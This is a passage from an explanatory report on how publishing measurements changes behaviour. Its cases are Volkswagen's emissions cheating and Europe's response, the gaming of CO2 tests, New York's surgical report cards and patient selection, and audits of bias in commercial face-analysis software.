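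Publishing the road results was not enough, since Volkswagen went on selling the cars and misleading the regulators for more than a year afterwards. The plea agreement doesn't describe customers, investors or journalists as playing any part in the admission, although a prosecutor's document will naturally concentrate on the law. The August script is better evidence of Volkswagen's motive, because it shows that the company wanted permission to sell next year's cars. The power to refuse a certificate probably deserves most of the credit for the admission, but CARB had this power all along and started asking questions because of the road measurements. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia engineers, said that ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated and CARB carried the torch.

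The Audi episode also shows the limits of that power. CARB withheld an approval and asked the right question, but a false answer was enough for it to grant the approval.

The Clean Air Act notice to Volkswagen covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The 3.0-litre cars brought the total to about 590,000. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit and the larger ones up to nine times. EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which halted their sale (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

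The main American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |
| Settlement for the 2.0-litre cars | Up to $14.7 billion |
| Settlement for the 3.0-litre cars | $1 billion |

These figures, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, work out at about $34,000 per car. Much of the money was not a fine. According to DieselNet's *VW to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US emission violations*, up to $10.03 billion of the largest settlement was for buying back cars and compensating owners, and the other $4.7 billion was for reducing pollution and investing in zero-emission vehicles.

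Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. By July 2026 it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to a Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. These costs are far larger than the effects on share prices that economists found for toxic releases. Volkswagen faced them because it broke the law, and a company that had published bad but honest figures would have faced none of them.

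Under the settlements, Volkswagen had to buy back cars or modify them. In 2017 and 2018, EPA and CARB approved modifications for most of the affected models. The agencies rejected one proposal, for Passats with manual gearboxes. The settlements also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment used to expose it.

A week after its notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its routine checks. The West Virginia team later tested other makers' cars, including five Jeep and Ram diesels, both on laboratory rollers and on the road (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*). Carmakers now had to expect that someone might compare their cars' laboratory and road results.

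### Road tests in Europe

The European Commission was already preparing road tests before the scandal. In October 2014, eleven months before EPA's notice, ICCT (2014) published road results for 15 diesels from 97 trips covering 6,400 km. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data already belonged to a Commission working group whose job was to add a road test to the approval process.

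The scandal probably hurried the work along, but it didn't produce a strict limit straight away. In October 2015, when Volkswagen was in the news every day, the member states agreed to let cars emit more than twice the laboratory limit on the road. The permitted ratio of road to laboratory emissions is called the conformity factor. For a diesel car with the European laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, it has worked like this:

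| Newly approved models from | Permitted ratio | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Some allowance is reasonable because portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, but letting cars emit 2.1 times the limit in road tests was mostly a concession to carmakers that needed more time to comply. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowances in court and won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

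Even the first, loose version of the road test seems to have reduced emissions. Roadside measurements of passing cars' exhaust show much lower NOx from diesels approved under the test than from those approved just before it. This is good evidence because the measurements don't rely on the makers' figures or on a route that software could recognise. The drop was mainly due to legal limits, since ICCT and others had been publishing high road results for years before the limits applied.

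The EU also changed who checks cars. Since September 2020, member states have had to test some cars already in use, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car. Previously a maker mainly had to satisfy the national authority that approved the model, often the one in its home country.

### What the courts count as cheating

Other makers' diesels also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, often because their software reduced the pollution controls in cool weather or at other times the test didn't cover. Courts have disagreed about whether such software is illegal.

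In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Volkswagen software that ran part of the pollution control fully only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device, since European weather is often colder than that. Carmakers could justify such software only by an immediate risk of engine damage that would make the car dangerous to drive, and not even then if the car would need the exception for most of the year. In 2023 the court added that buyers could be entitled to compensation from a carmaker even if it had only been negligent.

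The English High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million people against a range of makers. The trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device is a defeat device only if it senses the test and operates with the purpose of making the pollution controls work better during it. Showing that the controls worked less well the rest of the time was not enough. Both sides agreed that these cars, made between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

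The court rejected most of the allegations but made adverse findings about an injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars and a coolant temperature setting in some Mercedes cars. However, Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge said the Mercedes setting did not reduce the effectiveness of the pollution controls. Mercedes had removed the setting in an update in December 2015, three months after the EPA's notice about Volkswagen. The company may have acted then because it feared similar treatment, though the court's summary does not include this explanation.

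The ruling makes road measurements less useful to someone who wants to sue, because a claimant has to show what the software was for, and a portable instrument can't measure that. The judge also considered a wider definition in case hers was wrong. Under that definition, claimants would have to prove that a particular setting had made the controls less effective, which usually takes test data as well as an analysis of the software on paper. She found none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory. More of the devices would have been illegal under the wider definition, including some from every lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still have failed.

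Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, objects that the judge declined to follow several of the EU court's key decisions, which British courts have been free to do since Brexit. The firm plans to ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal. The claimants did win one important point, that individual owners can sue over a breach of the emissions rules. A trial on the consequences of any breaches was due to start in October 2026. In the meantime, the carmakers asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. A bill of that size could discourage future claimants even if these ones eventually win.

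### The gap in carbon dioxide

European carmakers also produced misleading carbon dioxide figures, mostly without breaking the law. A car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so drivers can measure the gap between official and real figures with a fuel receipt and an odometer. The ICCT estimated that real fuel consumption was less than 10% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001, and about 40% above it by the mid-2010s.

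Reynaert and Sallee investigated why the gap grew, using records of 66 million fill-ups by Dutch drivers with a company fuel card. The drivers entered their odometer reading each time, so the researchers could work out how much fuel each car really used. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, then rose rapidly to more than 50% on average for 2014 models. The pattern was similar for all the makers.

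The timing suggests that carmakers gamed the test. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the cars each maker sold, which it enforced from 2012. If makers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions. The test had already existed for about a decade, but until then makers had much less to gain from a low result.

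Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap larger in every year, and may be why it is larger here than in ICCT's estimates. It doesn't explain why the gap grew so much after 2007.

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. Suppose, for example, that a model's official consumption falls from 6.0 to 5.0 litres per 100 km, while its consumption on the road falls from 6.6 to 6.25. The official improvement is 1 litre and the real one is 0.35, so 65% of the improvement is false. Road consumption was 10% above the official figure and is now 25% above it. Extrapolating to all of Europe, Reynaert and Sallee put the climate cost of the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming that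 each ton of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage.

More surprisingly, they found that car buyers probably gained from the gaming, even those it fooled. A false rating can harm a buyer by leading her to choose the wrong car. Without an emissions policy, it would also let the maker charge more, because the car would seem cheaper to run. But under an emissions limit, a maker that complies honestly has to sell more small, efficient cars, for instance by raising the price of large ones. Gaming the test lets the maker avoid this, so someone who wants a large car can buy it for less.

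The researchers simulated both effects with a model of the European car market. Over a wide range of assumptions, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from choosing the wrong car. This comparison counts only buyers' private interests and leaves out the climate, which the policy was supposed to protect. It also depends on a model of what people would have bought and paid if makers had been honest, which nobody can observe. But it suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on customers to stop this sort of gaming, because a buyer who spends more on fuel than she expected may still be better off than under an honestly enforced limit.

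Competition made the problem worse. In the simulations, the limit roughly tripled what a single maker could gain by gaming while the others were honest. Publicity did little to counter this. The ICCT and several newspapers reported on the gap while it was still growing, but makers were rarely breaking a rule, so regulators usually had no one to fine.

From September 2017, the EU replaced the old driving cycle with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which is longer and faster and leaves makers less room to prepare the car. It also required all new cars from 2021 to carry a meter that records their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel on the road than in the test. That is about half the gap under the old cycle, though the two figures come from different kinds of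 data. Changing the test seems to have done more to narrow the gap than years of reports about its faults.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, did far worse. Their carbon dioxide emissions averaged about 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because the official calculation assumes people will drive mostly on electricity. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running and none without it. If the calculation assumes that 80% of the driving is electric, the official figure is 20% of 150, or 30 grams. If the owner seldom plugs it in and only 30% of the driving is electric, the car emits 70% of 150, or 105 grams, which is 3.5 times the official figure.

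That result can occur without a maker tampering with the car. When a company gives its staff plug-in hybrids for the tax break and also pays for their fuel, they have little reason to charge the battery. In 2025 the EU began to assume less electric driving for newly approved models. The meters now record cars' actual consumption, but the EU still uses the laboratory figures to judge whether makers meet their carbon dioxide targets.

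## Hospital report cards on surgical deaths

A surgeon can lower her patients' death rate by refusing to operate on people who are likely to die, though she can do much less to prepare a patient than a carmaker can do to prepare a car for an emissions test. Researchers have argued for thirty years about how often surgeons turn such patients away when a government publishes their patients' death rates.

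New York State began collecting the results of coronary artery bypass operations in 1989. In a bypass, the surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in a heart artery. The newspaper Newsday sued the state for the data, and *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* dates the modern era of government report cards from the settlement. New York first published death rates for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

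### Adjusting for how ill the patients were

A raw death rate makes whoever treats the sickest patients look worst. New York therefore uses risk adjustment, which corrects outcomes for how difficult the cases were. Hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the kidneys have failed. Statisticians use data from thousands of operations to work out how much each fact raises the chance of death, and then estimate that chance for every patient. They add up the chances for a surgeon's patients to get the number of deaths to expect if she matched the state's average performance.

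Suppose two surgeons each operate on 200 patients and four of each surgeon's patients die. Both have a raw death rate of 2%, which is also the state average. Surgeon A has 150 patients with a 1% chance of dying and 50 with a 3% chance. Surgeon B has 100 with a 1% chance and 100 with a 5% chance.

| Invented example | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 4 | 4 |
| Expected deaths | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
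| Observed ÷ expected | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate (ratio × 2%) | 2.7% | 1.3% |

Real differences between hospitals are usually smaller. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) lists 185 bypass operations and four deaths in 2015 for each of two hospitals, Ellis Hospital and Staten Island University Hospital. Staten Island's patients were slightly sicker, so its risk-adjusted death rate is lower, at 1.84% compared with 2.12% for Ellis. But four deaths are too few to tell the hospitals apart. The 95% confidence interval for Ellis runs from 0.57% to 5.44%, and Staten Island's is almost as wide. Of the 38 hospitals, only University Hospital in Brooklyn, where six of 36 patients died, differed significantly from the state average.

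Even perfect risk adjustment leaves a surgeon some reason to refuse a hard case. Say a surgeon has operated on 100 patients, with two deaths expected and two observed, so her ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1. She is now considering a patient with a 20% chance of dying. If he lives, her ratio falls to 2/2.2, or 0.91. If he dies, it rises to 3/2.2, or 1.36. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 1, so the adjustment is fair. But a surgeon who fears a bad score more than she values a slightly better one will still prefer to refuse. She may also notice a frailty that the state's data don't record, in which case the adjustment understates the patient's risk and is unfair to her even on average.

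### Whether fewer patients died

The early results looked excellent. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass without other major heart surgery in the state from 1989 to 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a 41% drop.

The raw rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the 41% drop comes from adjusting for patients having become sicker, according to the hospitals' own records. They may well have been sicker, but a hospital can also improve its score without improving care by recording more of its patients' ailments, which raises its expected deaths. The state checks samples of medical records and makes hospitals correct mistakes, which limits this gaming but probably can't eliminate it.

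Deaths after bypass surgery also fell in Massachusetts, which had no report cards. Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that the state's risk-adjusted mortality fell by 35% between 1990 and 1992 and by 42% between 1990 and 1994.

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues replied in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998) with national data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of bypass patients who died within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. If New York would otherwise have followed the national trend, its death rate was about 17% lower as a result of whatever the state did differently. That would still mean many lives saved, but the reduction is much smaller than 41%, and some of the fall came before the state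 had published anything.

These figures cover only people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, the death rate will fall even if surgery doesn't improve.

### Who had surgery after publication

Dranove and colleagues dealt with this problem by following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they went on to have surgery. Surgeons can't choose who is in this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and the patient usually ends up in whichever hospital the ambulance reaches first. The researchers used Medicare records of about 1.8 million such patients from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states (a difference-in-differences design). They measured how ill patients were beforehand by their hospital spending in the previous year.

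Bypass patients' illness before surgery, measured this way or by days spent in hospital, fell by about 4% to 5% in the two states relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall, so surgeons were operating on a healthier group of patients.

The next table separates heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, about 29% of the total, from those who had not. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect. Angioplasty, the main alternative to a bypass, opens a blocked artery with a balloon.

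| Change within a year of the heart attack, in percentage points | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.8 to +1.4 | About 0 |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.0 to −1.7 | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

Healthier patients had more bypasses and gained little from them. Sicker patients did worse, although the increase in their deaths was statistically significant only at the top of the range. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Heart failure among sicker patients rose by 2.1 points, calculated from the paper's coefficients. The paper's text gives this rise as 2.3 points, which is actually the gap between sicker and healthier patients.

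When the researchers counted only bypass patients, as earlier studies had, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore look like a success or a failure in the same Medicare records, depending on whether the count includes patients who did not have surgery.

The one clear benefit was that sicker heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. The researchers took this as a sign that patients were reaching the hospitals best able to treat them. But they concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

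The evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients is stronger than the evidence of how much harm this did. Even if every sicker patient who missed an angioplasty had then developed heart failure, that would explain at most 1.7 points of the 2.1-point rise in heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, which they could not fully observe, explain the rest. When they compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the rise was about 1.5 points. Because only two states published report cards, anything else that changed heart care there could distort the results.

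They also warned against reading their results as a case against all report cards. Their data covered four years at most, and better surgery might take longer to show up. They suggested reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation. A hospital then couldn't improve its heart attack death rate by declining to operate on a patient, because the patient would still be counted.

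### Evidence against widespread avoidance

In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Peterson and colleagues found no sign that New Yorkers had trouble getting surgery. The share of older residents who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, and heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. Neither finding rules out avoidance of sicker patients, since Dranove and colleagues also found that bypasses increased overall, but all of the increase was among healthier people. Another study from the 1990s found that more high-risk patients were leaving New York for surgery, which would be leakage, as when power companies moved emissions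 to plants that didn't report.

The best evidence against avoidance of high-risk patients comes from *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004), which studied New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having significantly high mortality, the hospital did about five fewer bypasses a month, a drop of roughly 10%. All of the drop was among lower-risk patients, and the number of high-risk operations didn't change significantly. If these hospitals had been turning away high-risk patients to improve their scores, the drop should have been among those patients instead.

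This conflicts with Dranove and colleagues' findings less directly than it seems to. Cutler and colleagues compared New York hospitals with one another, so their comparison wouldn't show whether surgeons throughout the state had become more cautious in 1991. They also measured risk by the factors the state records, but a surgeon trying to improve an adjusted death rate would avoid patients with risks the state doesn't record.

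Death rates at the identified hospitals fell by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8%, and stayed lower for three years. Some of that fall was probably due to chance, because a hospital is more likely to be identified after an unusually bad run. Hospitals that the state identified as unusually good did not gain a significant number of patients.

Ashish Jha, who studied New York's bypass surgery results from 1989 to 2002, found that patients could greatly reduce their chance of dying by choosing a top performer. But the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* quotes him as saying there was "no real evidence" that patients used the ratings this way. Surgeons reacted more than patients did. According to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, surgeons with the highest death rates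 were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card came out. That may have protected patients, but each surgeon had so few deaths that some of those who left may just have been unlucky.

Since 2006, the New York State Department of Health has excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition with dangerously low blood pressure, from its published results. Surgery may be these patients' best chance of survival, and the department did not want surgeons to avoid such cases out of worry about their scores. The exclusion removed 610 operations, 1% of the total, from the 2013–2015 report.

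### Published, private and no reports in Wisconsin

A hospital may also learn something new from its published death rate. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of that information, researchers need a comparison group of hospitals that receive their results privately. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) makes this comparison in Wisconsin.

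In 2001 a group of employers around Madison published a report on deaths and complications at 24 hospitals. It listed the hospitals in order of performance, and readers found it in their local newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive a private report on their own results or no report. They later dropped seven hospitals for lack of data. Their follow-up, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the hospitals' results again after two years. Maternity care had the most bad scores, so it gives the clearest comparison:

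| Maternity care | Published | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities after nine months, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still low-scoring after two years | 1 of 8 | About two-thirds of 15 | Slightly fewer than two-thirds of 12 |

Low-scoring hospitals that received private reports got the same bad news about themselves, but far fewer of them acted on it. Patients switching hospitals doesn't explain the difference, because hospitals with published results neither gained nor lost a significant share of patients, and their managers hadn't expected to. Wisconsin patients may have had unusually little freedom to move, because most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital. Managers of low-scoring hospitals did correctly expect damage to their public image.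 Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, and two years later 46% still could.

The 24 hospitals with published reports were those in the employers' area, not a random sample, and years of dealing with those employers may have made them more ready to respond. Hospitals also reported their own improvement activities. The two-year results don't depend on these self-reports, but they are less solid than the table suggests. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, the hospitals with published reports had improved no more than those with private reports. The difference reappeared only when they left out one large hospital whose rating had worsened, which is weak evidence because they chose the exclusion after seeing the results.

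By contrast, hospitals were randomly assigned to get a private report or none, and in the adjusted analysis those that got one improved significantly more. The Wisconsin study is therefore fairly good evidence that information helps, and suggestive evidence that publicity helps more.

Publicity may also make surgeons avoid hard cases. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) cites two studies, one by Dranove and colleagues, in which public report cards led to both better care and more selection of patients. Maternity wards probably can't choose their patients as freely as heart surgeons can, so Wisconsin's maternity results are weak evidence about this risk.

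### Later programmes and reviews

Other programmes have had mixed results. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of a scheme in Cleveland, where deaths fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. Massachusetts, which had no report cards in the early comparison, made them mandatory in 2002. A study of the next 13 years found better results there than in the country as a whole, according to Medical Xpress' *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting associated with better patient outcomes* (2018). But bypass deaths in Massachusetts had fallen by 42% before anyone published the figures, so good results afterwards aren't strong evidence that publication helped.

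Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, reviewed research from 2000 to 2026. They found signs of modest improvement in some outcomes, but also avoidance of high-risk cases and less willingness to try new techniques. They want published figures to come with better risk adjustment and expert interpretation. They didn't formally grade the studies or combine their results, so the review can't show whether the improvement outweighs the harm to patients whom surgeons turn away.

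## Audits of commercial face-analysis software

Face-analysis software is easier to compare fairly than surgeons are, because an outsider can buy ordinary access to several companies' products and test them all on the same photographs.

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three companies' software for labeling a face as male or female. The companies soon released much better versions. In 2020, two of them, along with Amazon, said they would not sell face recognition to the police, and people often credit the audits with that too. There is good evidence that the audits led the companies to improve their software, but much less evidence that they ended the sales.

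### What Gender Shades measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. None of the three companies reported accuracy on existing gender classification tests in its documentation.

Those existing tests mostly used photographs of lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They judged each person's sex from their name, title and appearance. The table gives the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

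| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's average error rate of 6.3% amounted to about 80 mistakes, most of them on darker-skinned women. The 271 women in that group accounted for about 56 mistakes, compared with 19 for darker-skinned men, five for lighter-skinned women and none for lighter-skinned men.

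The average error rate also depends on who is in the test. A US government collection of faces from 2015, which its makers had meant to be geographically diverse, was 59% lighter-skinned men and 4% darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's software had made mistakes on these faces at the rate the audit found for each group, its average error would have been about 2.2%, even though it would have mislabelled one darker-skinned woman in five.

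The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups. Photo quality is therefore not the main explanation. Skin colour itself may not be either, because the companies' training photographs may have included too few women with similar features or hairstyles.

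### Advance notice and the retest

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018. IBM had a new version of its software ready when the researchers presented the paper later that month, and Buolamwini presented IBM's new results along with the old ones. The procedure resembles one from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to respond, and then publishes. Advance notice gives a company a chance to correct the researchers' mistakes and makes it harder for the company to complain that it had no warning.

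In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested software from two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos.

| Error for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
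| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 93%, Face++ by 88% and IBM by about half. Average error also fell at all three companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and the error rate for lighter-skinned men did not rise. IBM released its new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

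The fix seems to have been fairly cheap. IBM and Microsoft both implied in their announcements that the improvement came from more varied training data. A company that can deal with bad publicity by retraining a model has less reason to resist than one that would have to rebuild a refinery.

### How much the naming explains

Amazon and Kairos had error rates in 2018 like those of the named companies in 2017, which suggests that being named led those companies to improve. This evidence is weak because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have been improving too, and a difference-in-differences calculation is impossible without the earlier measurements.

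There were also only five companies, so the three named ones would have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten by chance. The researchers deliberately picked the other two, Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos's founder had written about the problem, yet its software still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps knowing about a problem matters less than being named for it, or perhaps Kairos, as a small company, had less data and fewer engineers to fix it with.

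The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, within months of the notice. The fact that accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women is weaker evidence than it seems, because any general improvement would have removed the most errors from the group that had the most.

The companies could also have trained their software for this test. The researchers had not given anyone their photographs, but the paper named the six parliaments, whose portraits were on public websites. Raji and Buolamwini used the same faces both times, so their results can't show how well the new versions worked on other people. They also left out photographs in which the software found no face, so a product that failed to detect the hard faces would have scored better than one that tried to classify them.

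IBM made its own copy of the test and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule removed many of the answers most likely to be wrong. A company can calculate its own error rate correctly and still mislead readers who don't know which answers it counted.

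IBM's efforts to improve also did some harm that the test didn't measure. To get more varied faces, the company built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs people had posted on Flickr. Those people had not agreed to have their faces used for face recognition.

### Amazon's response

Amazon disputed the findings as soon as they appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon's Rekognition has one feature that describes a face, for instance by guessing the person's sex, and another that matches a face to a known person. The researchers had tested the feature that describes faces, not the matching feature that police use.

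A high error rate for gender labels doesn't show that the software will match a suspect to the wrong person. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in *Note to Press* (2019) that almost all the news coverage had missed this distinction. But Amazon sold both features, and the error rate was a fair measurement of gender labeling, the feature that Raji and Buolamwini tested.

Wood also wrote that Amazon had improved the software in November, after the retest. Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference between the groups. He gave no error rates. Comparing ethnic groups can also miss the problem that Gender Shades found, because a group such as African Americans includes a wide range of skin tones. Buolamwini and Gebru had classified people by skin type for that reason.

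To test the matching feature, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at its recommended confidence threshold of 99%. But raising the threshold always reduces false matches while causing the software to miss more true ones, and Amazon didn't report how many true matches the software missed.

More people then put pressure on Amazon. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent researchers had signed a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. The signatories included a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, according to Biometric Update. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* describes a resolution some shareholders filed to restrict sales to governments, and a similar demand that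 90 civil rights and other groups made of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon kept selling face recognition to the police for another year.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-matching software, the kind Amazon said critics should examine. In December 2019 it published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases.

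In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. False positives, in which the software matches two different people, were often 10 to 100 times more common in these tests for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In one-to-many tests, the software searches a database for a face, as in police searches. African American women had the most false positives in these tests.

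Results varied widely between algorithms. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, and the one-to-many algorithms whose results differed least between groups were also among the most accurate. As with gender labels, developers apparently didn't have to choose between fairness and accuracy.

The higher error rates, such as one in 10,000, matter in a search even though they are small, because the software compares each face with everyone in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never confuses a woman with a man. For a woman who isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000,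 or about 18%. For a man who isn't in it, the chance is about 0.8%, so the woman is about 23 times as likely to be falsely matched, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

NIST has repeated the tests ever since. In its December 2025 summary, it reports that the leading algorithms are very accurate and cope increasingly well with poor photographs, but still generally make more errors for some groups. In one case, false positives were about 200 times more common for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and in one they were about 19 times more common for West African women. These ratios partly reflect the test database, which had over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and fewer than half as many West African women. Correcting for that changes the ratios to roughly 60 and 50, respectively. For another algorithm, no group's false-positive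 rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The NIST scientist who led the 2019 study reports in a talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), that false match rates still vary by demographic group for most of the one-to-one algorithms that developers submit. In his example, an algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched different Nigerian women over 65 in about one of every 72 comparisons, and different young Polish men in about one of every 16,000. The test used high-quality portraits, so poor photographs can't explain the difference. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that developers may have trained such algorithms on too few people from the affected groups.

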